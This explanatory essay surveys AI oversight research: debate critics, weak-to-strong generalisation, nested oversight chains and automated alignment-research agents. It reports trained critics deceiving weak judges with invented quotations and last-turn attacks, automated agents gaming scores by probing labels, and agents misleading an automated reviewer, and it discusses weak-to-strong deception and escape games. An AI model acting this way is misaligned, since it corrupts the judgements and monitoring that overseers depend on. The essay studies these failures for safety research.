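A rebuttal from the generator helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, perhaps because of how much the judge needs the help, or because training gives critics a reason to bluff. The critic often invented quotations when facing the weakened judge, and a rebuttal let the generator answer them.

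In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw worse behaviour from critics. They trained Qwen3-30B on school competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge soon rejected many correct solutions. The same approach also fooled a stronger judge, but more slowly.

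The proposer nevertheless kept improving, and did better than a model trained by consultancy with the weaker judge. This was possible because the training compared several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the judge approves 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most right solutions, but a right solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. Training can therefore work with a badly misled judge, as long as the critic's tricks don't erase that difference. Wells and colleagues warn that the result comes from a single run of each method, and that they put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy.

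It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting critiques as well made no measurable difference, but the main tests used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in early tests that a fixed critic did no better than no critic. This may be because training can teach the generator new tricks that a fixed critic doesn't learn to catch, while selection can only pick from what a model already writes.

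### The distance to a superhuman system

Most of the gaps between judges and debaters in these experiments were modest. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 could solve about 67% of the problems itself, only eight points below the best result from debate training. The widest gap was between the two Gemini models: the judge solved one puzzle in eight and the debater solved five in eight. Debate still helped there, which is one of the most encouraging results so far. But the solver of these puzzles has to find a rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and a judge can test a proposed rule on the examples supplied. A superhuman system might propose something that people could neither work out nor test.

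A wider gap between judge and debaters could also remove the benefit of debate. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that any benefit over direct answering required a judge that was weaker than the debaters but "not too weak". Engels, Baek and colleagues, who also tested debate in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), note that their version assumes both debaters argue in earnest. Two copies of a misaligned model might not do so if they shared an aim that didn't include winning the debate.

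The tasks also had answers that a computer or an answer key could confirm. Researchers need such answers to tell whether debate worked, but developers would need debate only for questions where they lack them. The most important cases are open-ended, such as judging whether a research plan is sound, and judges may find it harder in those cases to tell a persuasive critic from a correct one. Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that judges might also behave differently on political or ethical questions, where they start with strong opinions. Researchers could test some of this now by having experts assess the results, as Cotra proposed for sandwiching.

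Critics learned to pressure and deceive weak judges after fairly little training, even though they were rewarded only with points and had no goal of escaping control. There is no obvious reason why a more capable critic would be worse at this. The gains from critique are less certain to last as critics become more capable, because they depend on the judge checking what it is told.

The difference between human and AI judges matters because developers can't use people for most of the judging. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of human work for their experiment, and Kenton and colleagues collected eight verdicts on every solution throughout training. In practice, an AI model has to do most of the judging, perhaps after developers have trained it to match human verdicts on a sample of debates. Evidence that debate helps people does not show that it works with an AI judge. This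 is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a controlled weaker system to oversee a stronger one, since the weaker system would be the judge.

The evidence also gives LeCun some support. Debate improved one AI judge's verdicts and worsened another's, and it helped one pair of models but not another with nearly the same capability gap. If safety measures depend that much on the particular model, some of today's findings will not apply to later models.

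Findings about human judges should last longer, because people will stay much the same however superhuman systems are built. Researchers can learn now which false arguments people believe, when their confidence is a good guide and how best to combine their votes. This favours the early-work view, although more persuasive systems may expose weaknesses that present ones haven't.

Wells and colleagues suspect that companies will want to use their most capable model as the judge rather than a weaker one. Such a judge would be harder to fool. But people would find it as hard to check as the systems it was judging, so they would need some other reason to trust it.

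## Can a strong model learn more than its weak supervisor knows?

Debate and critique are meant to improve a judge's verdicts before developers train a model on them. Some verdicts will still be wrong, so it also matters what a strong model learns from flawed ones. It might copy the errors, or it might become more accurate than its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

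Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that included Leike and Sutskever, introduced the idea in December 2023. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, the team did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This model was the supervisor.
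2. The supervisor labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels. During this training the student never saw the correct answers.
4. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do at this task.
5. They tested all three models on fresh examples.

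They summarised each result as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. Then

PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A negative PGR means it does worse than its supervisor. When the ceiling is only a point or two above the supervisor, a tiny difference in the student's accuracy changes the PGR a lot, so it helps to look at the accuracies too.

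The results differed greatly between the three kinds of task. They were most encouraging on 22 sets of language questions, which the team had converted to a yes-or-no format and which covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. On these, students nearly always beat their supervisors. The PGR stayed above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

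In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones, and some strong students did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. Their pretraining data had included many chess games, and training on bad labels had masked some of the skill they gained from it.

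Students did worst at reward modelling, which in RLHF means predicting people's preferences. They usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and almost never more than a fifth. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the closest to what developers would have to do with a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on such a model without further research.

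### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from a label, even if the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for sticking to its own opinion. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

The supervisor's label is a probability, and the method rounds the student's verdict to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 40% chance of being right, while the student thinks it is right. With α at 0.75, the highest value the team used, the target is

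0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85

The student's own predictions have counted for more than the supervisor's labels. The weight on the student's predictions, α, starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the student learns something about the task before its predictions count. On the language questions, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

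The method sets the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers in each batch count as right, which works only if the trainers know roughly what share should be. It also reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it can help only if the confident ones are mostly correct.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried the method with openly available models in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student was Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and they used two supervisors. The table gives the PGR on three sets of questions.

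| Supervisor and method | Science (SciQ) | Yes-or-no reading (BoolQ) | Everyday situations (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, labels only | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, with confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-1.8B, labels only | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B, with confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

When GPT-2 was the supervisor, the confidence loss made the student worse than GPT-2 on BoolQ, but it helped on the same questions when the supervisor was better. Without the correct answers, developers could not have told whether it had helped or hurt. Lang and colleagues got better results by teaching the student to estimate whether it knew an answer, and using the supervisor's label only when it did not. This raised the PGR on BoolQ to 0.15 with GPT-2 as supervisor, but they needed correct answers from other tasks to teach the student to recognise what it knew.

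A supervisor could also label only the cases it is sure about. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. Models trained on puzzles rated up to 1,200 often improved on puzzles rated 1,500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, rated above 2,000, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Why can a student beat its supervisor?

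Before this training, the student goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A model that can write working programs has probably already learned the difference between code that does what a user asked and code that doesn't. The supervisor then has to indicate which distinction matters, and a few hundred flawed examples may be enough for that.

It also helps if the supervisor's errors are harder to learn than the truth. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that a student can correct wrong labels when it treats the wrongly labelled examples as similar to many correctly labelled ones. If each label independently has a 70% chance of being right, and the student effectively takes a majority vote among nine similar examples, the vote is right about 90% of the time. But if the supervisor gets every example of some kind wrong,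 all nine labels are wrong and the student learns the mistake.

Burns and colleagues tested how the type of error in a supervisor's labels affects what a student model learns, using sets of made-up labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. Students did much better than the labels they had trained on when the errors were random, but gained very little when they could reproduce the errors exactly. With real supervisors, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, although they should have been better able to copy them.

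Further training can also undo the benefit. When the gap between the two models was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes during the first pass through the data. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but the team could find that moment only by checking against correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same pattern in a simple mathematical model of image recognition. With plenty of data, the student corrected the supervisor's errors early in training, but it lost that gain when trained until it matched every label.

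### A theorem about disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's, and the error of each is the average squared difference between its answers and the truth.

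Suppose two connected rooms are both at 20 degrees, and a faulty thermometer gives 19 in one and 23 in the other. The student has already learned that the rooms must be equally warm, so it can only give one figure for both, and the closest fit to the two readings is 21.

Thermometer's error: (1² + 3²) / 2 = 5

Misfit: (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4

Student's error: 1² = 1, which is 5 − 4

The general proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. It treats the truth, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers as the corners of a triangle. The student's answers are the closest to the supervisor's that the student could give, so the angle at the student's corner is at least 90 degrees. The square of the side between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

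For this to hold, the answers the student could give must include the truth and the average of any two of those answers. The student must also find the closest fit. Charikar and colleagues showed that the result still roughly holds when the student can only get close to the truth and sees a limited number of examples. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to tasks where the model chooses between categories, as in most of OpenAI's experiments.

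The student in the example gained from knowing that the rooms match, which the readings did not show. A student flexible enough to answer 19 and 23 would have fitted the readings perfectly and learned nothing beyond them. If the thermometer had read 23 in both rooms, the student would have answered 23 too.

Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers. But to use the theorem to work out how much a superhuman student has improved on its human supervisors, they would have to be sure that the truth is among the answers the student could give. If the rooms really were at 19 and 23 degrees and the thermometer worked, the misfit would still be 4, but the student would have introduced all of the error.

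### The student has to know something first

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues studied when a student acquires the knowledge that lets it outdo its supervisor. They took copies of two open models that the developers had saved at different points during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each copy on labels from a model with about a seventh as many parameters. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had found more helpful or less harmful.

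The copies saved earliest in pretraining, including about the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later copies beat it, and then the gains levelled off. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition because the effect is missing until pretraining has gone far enough, although accuracy rose over a series of copies rather than all at once. The best predictor of whether a copy would beat the supervisor was how well a very simple rule, applied to the model's internal activity, could separate better answers from worse ones. The copy's skill at predicting text was a less reliable guide. In their mathematical version of the problem, a student without pretraining fails even if all its labels are correct.

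The study tested only two fairly small models on two related tasks, so the transition may look different in mathematics or programming. Still, the finding supports the idea that a weak supervisor mostly brings out what a model already knows. It also makes LeCun's point reasonable, because the method's success depends on how the strong system learned about the world, which is part of its design.

The supervisor also has to know something about the cases it labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another. In one test, a supervisor that had learned from ordinary photographs labelled photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

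The researchers also used wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. On average, the student recovered only about 2% of the gap. They then gave it three supervisors. The student started with examples on which all three agreed, then learned how much to trust each one. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any correct answers. This raised the average recovery to 16% of the gap (a PGR of 0.16). The supervisors differed only in their random starting points, so a panel of people with different expertise might help more.

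People overseeing a superhuman system would often have to judge work unlike anything they had seen before. These results are probably a better guide to that situation than the more favorable ones from 2023, when supervisor and student worked on the same kind of data throughout.

### Nine Claude agents try the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic had its own AI agents look for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. These have about half a billion and four billion parameters, a far narrower gap than the widest ones in OpenAI's experiment. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

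Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin, such as looking at the student's internal activity. The agents shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

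When the agents had no starting suggestions, they all soon settled on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the researchers' score. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps made them do worse, because they could no longer run a quick test of an idea before committing to it.

One of their methods treats the supervisor's label as a piece of evidence to weigh. Suppose the student starts out 80% sure that answer B is better, and the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on questions like this, picks A. The chance that A is better is then

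(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

The student trains on that figure instead of on the supervisor's "A". The method then uses the trained student to re-estimate how reliable each label is, and repeats the process. This reached a PGR of 0.78. Another method, which reached 0.93, rewarded the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two answers were swapped.

The figure of 0.97 should be read with caution. The researchers had tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for far more hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they chose methods using the same test that produced their final score. Results on tasks they had not worked on are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and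 0.47 on checking code. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's own first guesses were much poorer.

Next, the researchers tried the method with the 0.78 score on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, which doesn't match the technical account. The method relies on the strong model's own preferences between answers, and on this data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, since they only asked the model to pick A or B without reasoning first. They tried one method on one model, so the test doesn't rule out success with a different method or model.

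The agents also tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the supervisor irrelevant. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and sorted them by which AI model had probably written them. Some trained from many random starting points and kept whichever result scored best. Some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

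None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the cheating entries. It could do so because people still understood what the agents were doing and it had correct answers to compare with.

The study makes it much more plausible that later methods can improve substantially on the 2023 results. Whether developers should rely on AI systems for this kind of research is a separate question. For weak-to-strong generalisation, the result on Claude Sonnet 4 matters at least as much as the 0.97, because a method that works only for one pair of small models won't help anyone supervise a superhuman model.

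### How a superhuman student would differ

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. One is that a superhuman model, having read a vast amount of human writing, might be very good at predicting what a rater would say, mistakes included. If raters are right 90% of the time, a model that always tells the truth matches 90% of their labels, while one that predicts the rater perfectly matches all of them. Training on the labels therefore favours predicting the rater over telling the truth. The students in OpenAI's experiment had never learned to imitate small AI models, so they may have avoided copying their supervisors' errors more easily than a superhuman model would.

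The team tried an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now match every label by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to zero with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A real supervisor's mistakes would not be that easy to copy, but the results show that neither form of training would be reliable if imitation became easy.

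The other difference is that the students' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing these tasks well. It contains science questions with good answers, and its chess games came from fairly strong players. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might come from its own trial and error, with no human examples in the data, and might be harder to draw out.

Some evidence suggests that this isn't fatal. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. The student had therefore learned useful categories from the pictures alone. LeCun's proposed systems would also learn mostly from unlabelled images and video, so the effect might extend to them. But people sort pictures well,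 so this test is weak evidence about knowledge that no human has.

The team suggested testing how much these differences matter by having young children supervise the best current models. Children make human mistakes, which a language model may well be able to imitate. The experiment would be quite close to Cotra's story of the eight-year-old employer, except that adults who know the right answers could check the results.

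### Complying only where the supervisor can see

A student might also follow its supervisor on everything the supervisor understands and do something else on what the supervisor doesn't understand. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless answers while giving the stronger models a conflicting aim. In one version they directly rewarded harmful choices, and in another they trained the stronger models to be helpful, which sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

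The conflicting aim made the students get some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured what share of these cases the strong model knew about and the weak one did not. They found such cases across their experiments, and the share grew as the gap between the models widened.

"Deception" is a strong word for this, because no model needs to work out what its supervisor can see. An unsure supervisor gives labels near 50%, which barely push the student in either direction, so a competing reward will sway the student in those cases first. A wider gap also creates more cases that only the student understands, which could raise the share without any change in how the student behaves. The practical danger remains, though, because if training goes wrong mainly where the supervisor is ignorant, the supervisor's own checks will find little wrong.

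To address the more serious worry that a model might deliberately hide its aims, Burns and colleagues assume that a model fresh from pretraining will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. Developers could then draw out what it knows before training it to act on its own. Burns and colleagues say researchers still need to test this assumption. They also suggest drawing out several related judgements, such as whether a program is safe and whether a description of it is honest, and checking that they are consistent. This would more easily catch a model that was careless than one that kept its false answers consistent.

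Researchers could test this by planting a hidden aim in a student model, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents, and measuring whether weak supervision removes the aim or only hides it from the supervisor.

### Ability or good intentions?

Most of these experiments test whether training on poor labels can draw out a strong model's ability to give correct answers or predict people's preferences. A high PGR means that the model has the knowledge and uses it on the test, but doesn't show what the model would do if it had something to gain from a wrong answer. Even reward modelling, which seems closer to a test of good intentions, only tests whether a model can tell what people want, and a model could do that without intending to help them.

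The distinction is less damaging to OpenAI's plan than it may seem. Burns and colleagues wanted to draw out particular judgements, such as whether an action endangers people or whether a program contains a security hole. Developers could use a model that makes those judgements to check another system's work, which would help them control that system whatever its intentions. They could also use the model as a reward model when training the other system, in the hope of giving it good intentions.

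The second use is much more demanding, and OpenAI's experiment did not test it. The team measured how accurate the reward models were but never trained another model against them. Such training would risk reward hacking. A reward model that judges 95% of ordinary answers correctly could be wrong about most of the answers that a stronger model finds by searching for the reward model's mistakes.

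## Can each controlled system help control the next?

In OpenAI's chess experiments, a weak supervisor's labels drew out a fair part of a slightly larger model's ability, but almost none of a far larger one's. If small gaps in capability are easier to manage than large ones, people could first control a system only a little more capable than themselves, then use it to help oversee a somewhat stronger one. They could repeat this until the systems were far more capable than any that people could oversee directly.

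This chain, called *nested oversight*, is a middle position in the dispute between LeCun and his critics. Its supporters want work to start now, but they also want people to control each weaker system before relying on it.

### From "Chaining God" to the automated researcher

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed such a chain in 2007. In a summary of his paper, *Chaining God* (2008), he conceded that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI "seems ridiculous", but argued that it could work. People could not judge the most capable AI, but a slightly less capable AI might. A still less capable one could check that AI, and so on down to a system that people understood.

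The AI at the top would predict what would happen if it followed a given set of moral rules, and people would decide whether they could accept the result. Armstrong thought people were clueless at predicting such consequences but skilled at judging them. Leike and colleagues later based their approach to training on much the same assumption.

Armstrong expected the method to be slow. LessWrong's *AGI chaining* explains that each AI could improve only while its creator could still understand it, and that the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong called the method "an incremental approach" and said it reduced the hard problem of making AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

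OpenAI planned for the first AI in the chain to be an automated alignment researcher. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes how the company meant to align this system. It would train the model with help from other AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. It would then run automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst of them.

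Leike had argued for this approach in a 2022 essay. He wrote that people need only one system that is good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned, to help with the next, rather than a method of alignment that works for every future system. The system could be narrow, with human-level ability only in the areas the research requires. He also thought people could judge research more easily than produce it. On the AXRP podcast, Leike described the last stage as asking the automated researcher "to figure out how to align superintelligence".

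Leike's plan was a reply to people who wanted to wait, but it was also incremental. OpenAI would not have tried to align superintelligence until it had a roughly human-level system it could trust. The plan also needs much better control of that system than LeCun's approach does, because engineers can learn from a system that fails but cannot rely on the research it produces.

On the other hand, Leike's plan depends less on future systems resembling present ones. If world models replace language models, as LeCun expects, many lessons about controlling language models may no longer apply. But a language model that was good at research could also study world models.

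OpenAI dissolved Leike's team in 2024 but kept the goal of automating research. In September 2026 the company said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). This system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. It would research AI in general, so OpenAI could use it to make models more capable as well as to align them. Some people hope it would find new ways to align AI, while many safety experts fear what would happen once AI systems build their own successors.

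### How many steps should the chain have?

Each extra step is another chance to fail, though smaller steps seem safer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues worked out when the extra steps are worth it.

They treat each act of oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that is trying to defeat it. Both players have an Elo rating for the game. If the stronger system's rating is *d* points higher, then

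P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

If the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the overseer is rated 400 points lower, its chance is 1 in 11, and if it is rated 800 points lower, its chance is 1 in 101.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which is different from general ability. Engels and colleagues link the two with a curve in three parts. Below some level of general ability, a system can't play the game at all, and its rating is flat, as with toddlers at chess. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line. Eventually the system plays so well that more intelligence makes no difference, and the rating is flat again. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. Written out, the rating at general ability *g* is

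- E₁ when g is below g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ when g is above g₂

The slope α is the number of points of skill at the game a system gains for each point of general ability. The researchers tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the curve's three-part shape. A player who can always leave a multiple of five tokens is certain to win, so a model that has found this rule cannot get any better at the game.

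Now suppose that people want to oversee a system 800 points above their first trusted overseer in general ability. They divide the climb into *n* equal steps. After each success, the system they have just overseen becomes the next overseer. If both sides have a slope of 1, the rating gap in every step is

d = task gap − 800 + 800/n

The task gap is the difference at the game itself between the final system and the first overseer. The first two terms together give the rating gap between two systems of *equal* general ability, so they are negative when the task favours the overseer. The last term is the extra ability that the stronger system has in each step. The chain works only if every step does, and so

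P(chain succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))]ⁿ

The table applies this formula to three tasks. At equal ability, neither side has an advantage in one task, while the overseer has an advantage of 400 points in another and 800 points in the third.

| Number of steps | No advantage (task gap 800) | 400-point advantage (task gap 400) | 800-point advantage (task gap 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
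| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

Small steps help only when the task favours the overseer. Without an advantage, the overseer has less than an even chance at each step, however small, and the chance of succeeding at every step is lower still. With a 400-point advantage, dividing the gap into two steps gives the overseer an even chance at each. Four steps raise that to about 76% per step and give the best chance of succeeding across the whole chain. Eight steps make each one safer still, but the overall chance is lower than with four because more steps have to succeed.

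Engels and colleagues prove that, as the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best number of steps approaches

general gap × ln(10) / 400

For a gap of 800 points this is about 4.6, so even an overseer with a very large advantage should take only four or five steps. Adding steps soon stops helping, so developers who want a much safer chain have to find tasks that favour the overseer more. For example, an overseer might have an advantage if it can run a suspicious program as often as it likes before anyone uses the program.

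### Results from four games

The researchers had language models play four games against each other to see how large the overseer's advantage is in practice. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each game, the table gives the estimated chance that a chain with the best number of steps succeeds across a 400-point gap in these ratings.

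| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI systems argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden functions | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseer | 9.4% |

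Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other three games have far lower rates, but an overseer who guessed at them would almost never win. For all four games, the estimated success rates fall as the gap widens.

The column on general ability is more encouraging. In three of the games, the overseer's skill rises faster than its opponent's, so the overseer's position improves as the systems in the chain become more capable, and wider gaps justify more steps. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's skill rises faster. Two steps work best there for a limited range of gaps, and beyond that range a single step is the least bad choice.

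None of the percentages is a forecast. The 14 models, some of them from 2023, spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the 400-point figures assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the tested range. The researchers told the models to act deceptively, and a system trained to deceive might behave differently. The models were also playing the part of an AI that escapes, which is very different from escaping. Each experiment tested a single step rather than a chain. Engels and colleagues multiplied the steps' chances as if the steps were independent, and they acknowledge that errors in a real chain could build up or cancel out.

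A deeper problem is that, in the model, a system that loses to its overseer becomes the trusted overseer in the next step. Catching a system that hides code in a program does not make it honest. Developers would still have to retrain it and check whether the retraining had worked, and the games do not test either step.

The formula itself is likely to last longer than the percentages, and it shows how demanding a chain is. Engels and colleagues compare nested oversight with nuclear power, where American regulators look for a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. They also consider developers who have to repeat the process at regular intervals. If each round had a 10% chance of failing for good, people would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh round, since

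0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

### Automated researchers at work

Anthropic has tested whether AI systems can do the research that a chain would need. In an April 2026 study, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In August, Anthropic gave agents the more practical job of correcting bad behaviour in other models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure.

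For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the copy that proposed the method trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the five copies shared their findings on a forum. The rules forbade them to use the test questions or to make the small model imitate a more capable one.

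The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once. The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test did not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

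| Bad behaviour | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
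| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten, the best method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held when the researchers applied the agents' methods to models up to 4.7 times the size. The variety of tests mattered, because a search that used only one test did not produce a result that carried over.

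The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. However, the agents' figure averages their best methods from several runs, while the researchers' figure averages all their proposals. The researchers also submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents picked the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The result does show that trying many ideas quickly is very useful when a computer can score them, especially as an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

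In the part of the study closest to nested oversight, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap across all ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

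This is the best evidence so far that one link in a chain could work, but the two models were very close in capability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on an index that combines many capability tests. Sonnet 5 also didn't have to decide whether the stronger model was safe. People chose the ten behaviours, and a separate auditing tool called Petri scored the results by simulating conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In a real chain, the weaker system might also have to work out what to test for.

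The researchers later described their findings more cautiously. They first titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". They did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

The researchers found cheating here as well, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the monitor that looked for cheating was another copy of Opus 4.8, which might have the same blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal bad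 intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

### Can errors pass up the chain?

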